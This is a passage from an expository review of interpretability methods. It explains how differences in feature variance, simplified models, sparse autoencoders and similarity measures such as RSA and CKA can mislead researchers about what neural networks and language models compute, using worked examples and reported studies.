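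Much smaller changes flipped the hard answers. This fits the variance results, because a feature that is present in half of the inputs and has difference vector *d* contributes ‖*d*‖²/4 to the variance. A tenfold gap in variance therefore makes the easy vector about √10, or 3.2, times as long. The output layer compensates by responding more strongly to the hard direction. In this network, the easy feature's high variance correctly indicated that it was in use, but the hard feature did not contribute less to the output just because its variance was low.

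### What the small components contain

Lampinen and colleagues next kept only the top principal components of the last hidden layer and computed the network's answers from those. With two components, accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they dropped the top components instead, the easy feature failed first.

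For networks trained on one easy and one hard feature, a plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot could conclude that the network computed nothing but the easy feature. States with different values of the hard feature separated along the third component. Each additional easy feature moved this separation one component later, so with four easy features it appeared only in the sixth. The nonlinear plotting method t-SNE made the hard feature easier to see, but less so as the number of easy features grew.

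Truncation does similar damage in a language model. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected the activity in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 onto its top components. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose sharply:

| Components kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
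| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Salfati proposes that the importance of a direction is its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, where sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to a change along that direction. This works for the two-feature network, where the first unit has a variance of 9 but a sensitivity of 0. The proposal does not explain the results for GPT-2. Salfati found about the same average sensitivity in all 768 directions and concluded that importance must be spread broadly. But if sensitivity is equal in every direction, the product is as concentrated as the variance, and the top eight components should have been nearly enough.

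Part of the damage may come from *massive activations*, which are very large values that language models often produce in a few units at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the first component in the middle layers of the models they studied. The figure for GPT-2 was 97%. If it also held for Salfati's data, losing 1% of the total variance would mean losing a third of the variance outside the first component.

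The first component also matters. Massive activations attract attention to particular tokens, and Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which removing the weights that produce them severely damaged language models. GPT-2 therefore differs from the two-feature network, in which the largest component has no effect, though GPT-2 also depends heavily on the small remainder of the variance.

### Why features differ in variance

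Easy features might explain more variance only because networks learn them first. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training networks on the hard feature until they had learned it, then adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. Consider XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods have different intermediate steps and so produce different activity, and a regression on the feature's final value can miss those steps entirely. For example, a unit might count how many of the four inputs to the hard feature are 1. The average count is 2 whether the hard feature is 0 or 1, so the hard feature explains none of this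 unit's variance, even if the network uses the count to compute that feature.

Lampinen and colleagues accounted for such steps by giving the regression a separate label for every pattern of the relevant inputs. Four binary inputs have 16 patterns, and any function of those inputs is a weighted sum of the 16 labels. The gap in explained variance remained large when the network had learned both features together, but vanished when it had learned the hard feature first. In some of these latter cases, the patterns explained slightly more variance than the easy feature.

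This result shows where the missing variance can be, but not that all of it helps compute the hard feature. The patterns also capture anything else the activity retains about those four inputs. Before training, they already explained more variance than the easy feature did.

Several other properties of the training data also changed a feature's share:

- How common it is. The researchers trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each pair present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance, although the networks reported all four perfectly.
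- Where it comes in the output. Transformers that reported eight features of a string of letters, one after another, generally gave more variance to the features they reported earlier. This happened in the last layer of the decoder, the part that writes the output, and hardly at all in the encoder, which reads the input.
- How many answers it has. For English sentences, which noun played a given role explained much more variance near the output than whether that noun was singular or plural.

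Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features gain variance because they receive more training updates, so the network learns them earlier. But part of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. A feature present in a share *p* of the inputs contributes *p*(1 − *p*)‖*d*‖² to the variance, where *d* is its difference vector. If the difference vectors have equal length, a feature present in 10% of inputs explains only 36% as much variance as one present in 50%, even though the rarer feature may determine the answer every time it occurs.

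The easiest feature to learn does not always explain the most variance. The researchers trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance, as expected, since it was the easiest to learn. Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, also learned colour first, but shape explained the most variance at their last pooling layer. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced the labels to two classes per feature, colour and texture explained more than shape. With two classes but no extra objects, shape still explained the most, though by a smaller margin than before.

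A second exception involved dropout, a training method that switches off random units. Without dropout, the easy feature explained more variance with every optimiser. With moderate dropout, the hard feature explained slightly more variance in multilayer perceptrons trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser, but not in those trained with ordinary gradient descent. This reversal appeared only once training had fully converged; the easy feature still explained more variance when accuracy on the hard feature was 90–95%. In transformers trained on the letter strings, dropout had little effect on which features explained more variance.

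Because of these exceptions, researchers can't correct the results with a fixed scaling factor, as they could if easy features always had ten times the variance of hard ones. They would need to know how the architecture, the optimiser, the stage of training and the other features in the data had affected each feature's share of the variance. They would also need a list of the features, which is usually what they are trying to find.

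### Simplified models on harder data

A simplification can discard something important without visibly affecting familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on bracket sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, and their second layer found the matching opening bracket by comparing query and key vectors.

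The researchers used 1,000 training sequences to find the top singular vectors, which are closely related to principal components, and projected these vectors onto them. With four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for new sequences whose patterns of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still generalised almost perfectly, while the simplified model often disagreed with it. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original could still succeed. The simplified vectors seemed to retain coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions.

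Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one attention head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for another language. This head appeared to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

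One possible explanation is that the harder inputs depend on features with little variance, which the simplification removes. Lampinen and colleagues consider their truncation result a small-scale example of this. Another is that the directions came from training data, so a direction that matters for new inputs may have varied little in that data. Friedman and colleagues discuss both explanations but do not distinguish between them.

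A third experiment shows that simplified models can diverge from the original for reasons unrelated to variance. The researchers made the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket, which requires no choice of components. The simplified model matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone studying it would have overestimated how well the original generalised.

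### Sparse autoencoders and low-variance features

A sparse autoencoder has more freedom than PCA because its directions can outnumber the units and need not be at right angles. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at steering models and detecting concepts. PCA did better than autoencoders in some tests of locating information, but generally worse than simple methods trained on labelled examples.

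The reconstruction loss could still cause two kinds of error. An autoencoder might spend directions on signals that the model doesn't use, like *a*, or it might miss weak signals that the model does use, like *b*. The evidence for the first is fairly direct. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders to preserve GPT-2's output instead of its activity. They inserted each autoencoder's reconstruction into layer 6 and compared versions that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts:

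| Training goal | Active directions per token | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the activity in this layer | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the output and the activity in later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

The standard autoencoder needed about twice as many directions, so many of them must have contributed little to the output. Braun and colleagues also found a direction with little effect on the output that the standard autoencoder reproduced accurately and the third version did not. But when an autoencoder preserved only the output, the activity in later layers differed much more from the original, so the model may have been computing the same answers in a different way.

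Missed features are easiest to count in artificial data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activity from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. The directions were similarly strong when active, but some were active far more often than others, so the rare ones contributed little variance. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

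Variance can't be the only reason for these failures. In another test, every direction was equally common, so all had equal variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, but the other three types recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right directions.

Theoretical models suggest how rare and diffuse features could lose out:

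- Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that if all features are simple on-off directions of equal size, the best autoencoder with *N* entries learns the *N* most common ones. If a common feature instead has a continuous shape, such as a circle, the autoencoder may keep adding entries for smaller and smaller pieces of it and never reach the rare features. They could not establish whether this happens in real models.
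- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) contains a theorem about the penalty on strengths. If a behaviour comes with a simple cue, such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning, the penalty favours the cue and suppresses activity spread thinly over many directions. This could affect nonlinear features in particular, since Lampinen and colleagues argue that the different ways of computing them tend to spread their variance over more dimensions.

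In real language models, the largest component can also hide how much an autoencoder misses. Let *w*₁ be the first component's share of the variance. The share of the total variance that the autoencoder fails to explain is

*U*(total) = *w*₁*U*(first component) + (1 − *w*₁)*U*(rest).

Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the total error is close to (1 − *w*₁)*U*(rest). In Qwen-2.5-7B, where *w*₁ is about 99.9%, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

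The largest component also distorted their ranking of an autoencoder's features by importance, even though they used a causal test, setting each feature to zero and measuring how much the language model's predictions worsened. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Many of these features were fragments of the largest component. The fragments also pointed partly in other directions, where they normally cancelled one another out, so deleting one disrupted the cancellation and made the predictions much worse.

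Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing the first component before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the reconstruction. At the same sparsity, error outside the first component fell by 0.8% to 33.9%. They then tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the 50 highest-ranked features. A trial counted as a success only if the preference switched when the subject changed and stayed the same when another noun changed.

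| Model | Original ranking | Same autoencoder, fragments excluded from the ranking | First component removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |

The middle column shows that the original autoencoders already contained some features that could control agreement. These features fell outside the top 50 because fragments of the first component ranked above them.

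The problem is smaller or absent in some settings. Success on Gemma-2-2B was about 64–65% with every method. In several published collections of autoencoders, the error outside the first component is only 2–5% higher than the total error, partly because their developers rescaled the activity or removed extreme values before training. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component accounted for only 11% of the variance, and removing it did not make the top features more reproducible. The remedy also applies to only one direction, and the autoencoder still minimises squared error on everything else.

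None of these studies tests whether a standard autoencoder finds a low-variance feature that a network is known to use. Korznikov and colleagues knew every feature, but no network was using them. The other experiments used real language models, whose full set of features nobody knows. The small networks of Lampinen and colleagues would suit such a test, because their hard feature has little variance and a known effect on the output.

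### Real differences or biases

Lampinen and colleagues consider the objection that these effects shouldn't be called biases, because easy and hard features require different computations and a network can be expected to represent them differently. The difference in variance also affects the network's behavior, since it takes a larger change in activity to flip the output for the easy feature than for the hard one.

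A feature's share of the variance can affect later learning too. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activity to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. The paper also cites a study by Fel and colleagues of residual networks trained on photographs. Simpler features tended to matter more to those networks' decisions, although complex ones still contributed. In networks like these, high variance may be a reasonable sign of importance.

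The objection is a good reason not to dismiss differences in variance as artefacts of training, but it doesn't justify the linking assumption. In the central experiment, the network had to report both features, so a tenfold difference in variance between them did not reflect a difference in how much they contributed to the output. Lampinen and colleagues reply similarly that, whatever we call the differences, they mislead researchers who use PCA or regression. They also mislead researchers who compare the activity of two networks.

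Ignoring variance would not solve the problem. Dividing each unit of the two-feature network by its standard deviation gives the state (*a*, *b*), in which each feature explains half the variance. This stops the analysis from favouring *a* but gives no reason to choose *b*. In the network with 64 units in its last hidden layer, the two outputs can depend on at most two directions, so giving every dimension equal weight would fill the analysis with noise from at least 62 dimensions that have no effect on the answers.

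High-variance features are therefore sensible candidates to test first, but a feature's absence from the top components is very weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the representations found so far account for all of it. In the two-feature network, keeping only the first component makes half the answers wrong, so even a researcher who has never thought of *b* can tell that something is missing. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that this check needs inputs unlike those used to choose the components, because the simplified model can look almost perfect on familiar inputs.

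## Similar representations and similar computations

Differences in variance also distort comparisons between networks. Researchers often want to know whether two language models, or a vision model and a monkey's visual cortex, work the same way. Unit 12 of one network has no particular relation to unit 12 of another, so instead of comparing the systems unit by unit, researchers check whether the activity of both varies in similar ways over a shared set of inputs. They often take a close match as evidence of similar computations, which is the third linking assumption.

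### Three measures of similarity

To compare two systems with *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a researcher gives both the same inputs and records their activity, makes a table for each system showing how similar its activity is for every pair of inputs, and correlates the two tables. The tables are the same size even if one system has 40 neurons and the other has 4,000 units. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) point out in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that this lets researchers compare brain scans with recordings from single cells, or spiking neurons with vectors in a computer algorithm.

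*Linear predictivity* is the *R*² from the previous section, but with the other system's activity, rather than a feature, as the predictor. The score can depend on which system is used to predict the other.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is similar to RSA. It multiplies two tables of dot products entry by entry, sums the results, and divides by the product of the tables' norms, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

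Each measure ignores some differences and registers others. Rotating a system's activity or multiplying all of it by one number leaves its RSA and CKA scores unchanged, but stretching it along a single direction changes them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute over which differences a measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores every invertible linear change, since the next layer could reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that if a layer has more units than there are inputs, such a measure treats all representations of full rank as equivalent. They also pointed out that training is sensitive to these changes.

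### Comparisons with the two-feature network

The dot product of two hidden states (3*a*, *b*) and (3*a*′, *b*′) is 9*aa*′ + *bb*′. For a network with hidden state (0, *b*) it is just *bb*′. The four inputs form six pairs:

| Pairs of inputs | Number of pairs | Hidden state (3*a*, *b*) | Hidden state (0, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same *a*, different *b* | 2 | 9 − 1 = 8 | −1 |
| Different *a*, same *b* | 2 | −9 + 1 = −8 | 1 |
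| Both different | 2 | −9 − 1 = −10 | −1 |

The averages over the six pairs are −10/3 and −1/3. Subtracting them leaves 34/3, −14/3 and −20/3 for the original network, and −2/3, 4/3 and −2/3 for the other one, each occurring twice. The correlation is therefore

*r* = 2(−68 − 56 + 40)/9 ÷ √(2(1156 + 196 + 400)/9 × 2(4 + 16 + 4)/9) = −18.67 / 45.57 ≈ −0.41.

Both networks output *b* for every input, yet their tables are negatively correlated. The correlation is −0.44 when the tables use ordinary distances instead of dot products. Another network has the original hidden state (3*a*, *b*) but outputs *a*. Its table is identical to the original's, so the correlation is 1, although the two networks disagree on half the inputs.

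One more network has hidden state (3*a*, 0) and outputs *a*. Another scales down the first unit and scales up the second, giving (*a*, 3*b*), and still outputs *b*.

| Network compared with the original | Same function? | Table correlation | CKA | *R*² from the original | *R*² to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3*a*, *b*), outputs *a* | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3*a*, 0), outputs *a* | No | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9 |
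| (*a*, 3*b*), outputs *b* | Yes | −0.32 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, *b*), outputs *b* | Yes | −0.41 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.1 |

RSA and CKA both rank the networks in the wrong order for someone interested in function. Linear predictivity works well for the stretched network but can't detect that the first network outputs a different feature.

### Networks trained on the same hard tasks

Lampinen and colleagues found similar reversals in trained networks. In their 2024 experiments, they used RSA to compare multilayer perceptrons that each reported two features, with the same kinds of easy and hard features as in their work on variance. Two networks that both computed hard features (the parity of several inputs) looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. The main analysis used Euclidean distances, which are sensitive to variance, but cosine distance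 gave qualitatively similar results.

In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues compared a network that reported both an easy and a hard feature with networks that reported only one of them. Its representations looked very similar to those of the easy-only networks and very different from those of the hard-only ones. This resembles the table above, where (3*a*, *b*) and (3*a*, 0) have a correlation of 0.99. The hard-only networks' representations did not look particularly similar to one another, although the networks had all learned the same task.

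Variance can't explain this last result, because these networks had no easy output to dominate their activity. A better explanation is that different ways of computing a nonlinear feature can discard different information. For two networks that compute XOR in the two ways described earlier, the hidden states are:

| Inputs | "At least one", "both" | "Only the first", "only the second" |
|---|---|---|
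| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 produce the same state in the first network, as do 0, 0 and 1, 1 in the second. So no function, linear or not, can turn either network's set of states into the other's. The correlation between their tables of Euclidean distances is −0.79, even though both networks compute XOR perfectly. Whether they perform "the same computation" depends on whether the term includes the intermediate steps, which RSA correctly detects as different.

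The result also affects how neuroscientists evaluate models. They often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat this as a *noise ceiling*, the best score a model could reasonably achieve. But one brain may fail to predict another partly because the two represent an important feature in incompatible ways. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' comparisons, networks trained on several easy tasks matched networks trained on hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched each other. An easy-task network would therefore exceed the noise ceiling even though it couldn't solve any of the hard tasks.

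### One function, nearly arbitrary representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a network has in a case simple enough for proofs. Their network has two layers and no nonlinear functions, so its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and the hidden state is *h* = *W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ gives

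(*W*₂*Q*⁻¹)(*QW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

The hidden state changes from *h* to *Qh*, and the output stays the same. If *Q* is a rotation or reflection, the table of dot products stays the same too. Most other choices of *Q* change the table, for example one that turns (3*a*, *b*) into (*a*, 3*b*).

A network has further freedom if its inputs vary in ways that don't matter to the task. The hidden layer can carry this irrelevant information, such as feature *a*, in almost any form, as long as the second layer ignores it or cancels its effect.

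Braun and colleagues divided the networks that reach the lowest possible training error into four nested or overlapping types, according to what else they minimise. Here *X* contains the training inputs, so *W*₁*X* is the hidden activity, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

| Type of solution | Also minimises | Table of similarities |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Depends on the choice of weights |
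| Least-squares | ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖², the size of the overall function | Depends on the choice of weights |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

A general linear solution may respond in any way to input directions that never occurred in training, while a least-squares solution ignores them. Ignoring these directions doesn't restrict the hidden activity on the training inputs, so both types allow *task-agnostic* representations, whose similarity tables need not reflect the task. For example, Braun and colleagues found weights that let a network correctly place items in a hierarchy while the items' hidden states formed the shape of an elephant.

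The other two types have *task-specific* representations. Their hidden states can still rotate, but the similarity table can't change. In the hierarchy task, the table of the minimum representation-norm solution showed which items were close in the hierarchy. The table of the minimum weight-norm solution also reflected similarities between the inputs. So two networks that compute the same function may not match perfectly, even if both have task-specific representations.

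To test how this affects standard analyses, Braun and colleagues let networks drift randomly among solutions of the same type. RSA scores that involved a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function, while scores between task-specific networks stayed constant. Linear predictivity depended mainly on the types of solution and was only slightly higher on average for networks with the same function. Task-agnostic networks carry more information, so they predict other networks well but are hard for task-specific networks to predict.

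### Why parameter noise matters and input noise does not

Trained networks and brains often have representations that reflect their tasks, which is puzzling if nearly any representation will do. Braun and colleagues proved that these linear networks do not need such representations to generalise better or tolerate noisy inputs better, two advantages that might have explained them.

Adding noise *ξ* to an input changes the output by *W*₂*W*₁*ξ*. The average squared error from this noise is proportional to ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖², which depends only on the overall function. Requiring robustness to input noise therefore selects the least-squares solutions, which still include the elephant solution. Requiring good performance on new data also constrains only the overall function.

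Noise in the weights is different. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are small random errors in the two layers' weights, the output changes by

*W*₂*E*₁*x* + *E*₂*W*₁*x* + *E*₂*E*₁*x*.

The first term grows with the second layer's weights, and the second term grows with the hidden activity. The third doesn't depend on the weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is therefore a constant plus a fixed multiple of ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖². The minimum representation-norm solutions are the ones that minimise this sum, so only they are optimal.

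The two-feature network shows how unused activity can add error to the output. The first unit has an output weight of 0. If noise changes this weight to *ε*, the signal for *b* becomes *b* + 3*aε*. With hidden state (0, *b*), the same weight error has no effect. Noise in the input value *a*, by contrast, doesn't affect the original network's output, because it reaches only the first unit, whose weight is 0.

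Braun and colleagues then tested nonlinear networks, for which no complete theory exists. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting from small weights. Its similarity table initially reflected the digit classes. They then optimised the network so that its hidden activity for 1,024 training images, plotted together, looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any image in the training set.

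This preserved the labels but not necessarily the exact outputs. In a stricter test, they used changes that leave the whole function intact, such as adding hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero. These changes could also produce a task-agnostic table. As in the linear case, the added units did no harm when the inputs were noisy but made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights. Weight noise did less harm when units were duplicated, because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out.

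The elephants had to be put into the representations deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such representations. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent often prefers solutions with small weights, which would favour task-specific representations. If so, RSA could be informative about many trained networks, but a researcher who relies on it also assumes that training had this effect.

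### Confounds in the inputs

RSA can also give a high score because of the choice of inputs. For example, one vision system might respond only to how shiny objects are and another only to their shape. If the shiny objects in the test set happen to have similar shapes, the two similarity tables will match. Dujmović and colleagues call this a *mimic effect*. The match may disappear with other objects, which they call a *modulation effect*.

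To produce both effects in trained networks, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network on the ordinary photographs and others on copies with a single coloured pixel whose position indicated the category. The networks trained on these copies relied entirely on the pixel, with perfect accuracy when it was present and near-chance accuracy without it.

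In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On test images with the pixels, the similarity score between the pixel network and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. When they placed the pixels differently, the score was much lower, although those networks relied on a pixel in the same way. Without the pixels in the test images, all the scores were low.

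The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. A network that relied on a small patch matched the brain data as well as one trained on natural photographs.

Such a convenient arrangement of pixels would be a strange coincidence in real data, so the most realistic experiment placed the pixels without using brain data. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes arranging them by ordinary categories, with animate things in one part of the image, inanimate things in another, and faces and bodies grouped within those parts. The resulting network matched human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Placing the pixels at random lowered the match significantly. Real features such as colour and texture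 may follow the same categories, since a dog resembles a cat more than an aeroplane in both.

Dujmović and colleagues think RSA can still rule out models, because a mechanistically correct model of a brain must reproduce the brain's similarity structure. But they think it can mislead researchers who use it to choose among models. Even ruling out models requires a strict definition of a correct model. The network with hidden state (0, *b*) doesn't reproduce the original's table, yet it correctly accounts for everything the original uses.

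Some philosophers think a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations, so they would accept a match in similarity structure as a match in representation by definition. The confounds pose no problem for this view, but it doesn't address what most psychologists want to know, such as whether a system recognises objects by shape or by texture. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* similarly argues that standard alignment measures can't distinguish networks that share circuits from networks that merely produce indistinguishable aggregate outputs.

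### Do capable networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture, objective, data or type of input. As evidence, they compared the nearest neighbours of each image–caption pair in vision and language models, and found that the overlap grew with the models' capability.

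Later work disagrees about what is converging. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared each score with the scores from randomly paired inputs. After this correction, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared, while the growth in shared neighbours remained. They concluded that the models' representations become more similar in which inputs are close together, but found little evidence that the overall geometry does too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations, such as which inputs are neighbours, from the distances themselves, and tests both at local and global scales. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap in neighbours drops sharply on larger test sets, and inferred that the shared structure is coarse.

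Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict mainly because their tests differ in strength. Models that agree on all distances must agree on neighbours, but the reverse is false. Shi and colleagues also found problems with each interpretation:

- The correction for chance can create the loss of the CKA trend. Gröger and colleagues used the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the chance level of a maximum can itself grow with the model. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. At fixed layers, the trend kept its sign.
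- A larger test set has more inputs close to any given one, so finding the same ten nearest neighbours becomes a finer test. The overlap stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the test set.
- The global measure of relations, based on the shortest tree that links all the inputs, mostly repeats the local one. About 88% of the links that the models' trees share connect an input to its nearest neighbour.

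Global convergence therefore remains an open question. But even if every distance were the same across models, the models could still compute different functions, as the two networks with hidden state (3*a*, *b*) do.

### Shared representations and different reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) examined whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and calculated CKA for all 91 pairs.

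| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems, solved by 0–4 models | 0.897 |
| Easy problems, solved by 10–14 models | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

The models' representations were more similar on the problems that most of the models got wrong. Two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, did not change this pattern. Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906), so agreement on the answer doesn't explain the similarity. Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems make attention more diffuse, so that each model's activity depends less on its own strategy. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, but they did not manipulate attention to test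 whether it caused the similarity.

Mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang argue that arithmetic has few correct methods, so the models that succeed must work similarly. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. For common sense, CKA differed by only 0.007 between hard and easy problems.

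They also trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then applied each probe to the other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the corresponding directions changed 1.5% of answers in a test limited to the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% in a broader test.

The results show that models with highly similar representations can give different answers, which is enough to undermine the third assumption. They are weaker evidence that the models reason differently. The main evidence for that is the low CKA after the decision, but two networks can compute the same function with very different activity, so inferring different reasoning from dissimilar activity is also a linking assumption. The division into stages is uncertain too. The "after the decision" stage begins at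 the layer where a probe for correctness first beats chance, but information can become decodable before or after a model acts on it. Another comparison in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the steep drop probably depends on how the researchers chose and paired the layers.

Usama and Chang attribute the convergence to shared constraints on how the models process their inputs, since all of them are transformers trained on text with similar statistics. The high similarity of the untrained models supports this explanation, because they can't have learned a common model of reality. Braun and colleagues instead propose that systems converge because task-specific representations make them robust to noise in their parameters. RSA would be a reasonable guide to a network's function if similarity came from this robustness, but it would reveal little about the network's task if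 similarity came from shared architecture. So far, the robustness explanation has been proved only for two-layer linear networks.

### What high similarity guarantees

Some recent work defends a positive link between the two kinds of similarity. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ functionally similar for a task *Y* if neither contains information about *Y* that the other lacks:

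*I*(*Z*₂; *Y* | *Z*₁) = *I*(*Z*₁; *Y* | *Z*₂) = 0.

Two networks are representationally similar if the same holds with the whole input *X* in place of *Y*. If a task's correct answers are a function of the input, *X* contains all the information the task requires. Representational similarity therefore guarantees functional similarity on every such task. The converse does not hold, because two functionally similar networks may discard different details that are irrelevant to the task.

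The result also holds for readers limited to certain maps, such as linear ones, if applying two permitted maps in sequence gives another permitted map. *Usable information*, introduced earlier for probes, then replaces mutual information. Whether two representations are similar depends on which maps are permitted. For example, (3*a*, *b*) and (*a*, 3*b*) are different for a reader that can only rotate and uniformly rescale, but equivalent for one that can apply any linear map.

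Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory on 58 vision models, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. They measured functional similarity by *stitching*, or training a small map that feeds one network's activity into the later layers of another. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that the stitched network kept over 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also stitched well. In multilayer perceptrons, CKA and RSA closely tracked how well one representation could be reconstructed from the other by rotation and rescaling. The study did not include transformers, and it compared only networks of the same broad kind.

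*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also links similar representations to similar computations. It measures how well two networks' representations linearly approximate each other. Under assumptions about how representations relate to circuits, it proves that this measure bounds how far the networks' mechanistic interpretations can differ.

One reason Almudévar and Ortega's guarantee is compatible with the counterexamples is that it requires perfect similarity. Two representations can score nearly perfectly even when one has lost the feature that matters. The hidden state (3*a*, 0), for example, has a table correlation of 0.99 with the original but contains no information about *b*. If the first unit held 100*a* instead of 3*a* in both networks, the correlation would be even closer to 1.

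Stitching detects this loss, because feeding (3*a*, 0) into the original's output step gives 50% accuracy at best, while feeding in (0, *b*) gives 100%. It therefore ranks these two networks correctly, whereas RSA and CKA do not. A stitch in one direction shows only that the first representation has what the second network needs, so Almudévar and Ortega use the lower of the scores for the two directions.

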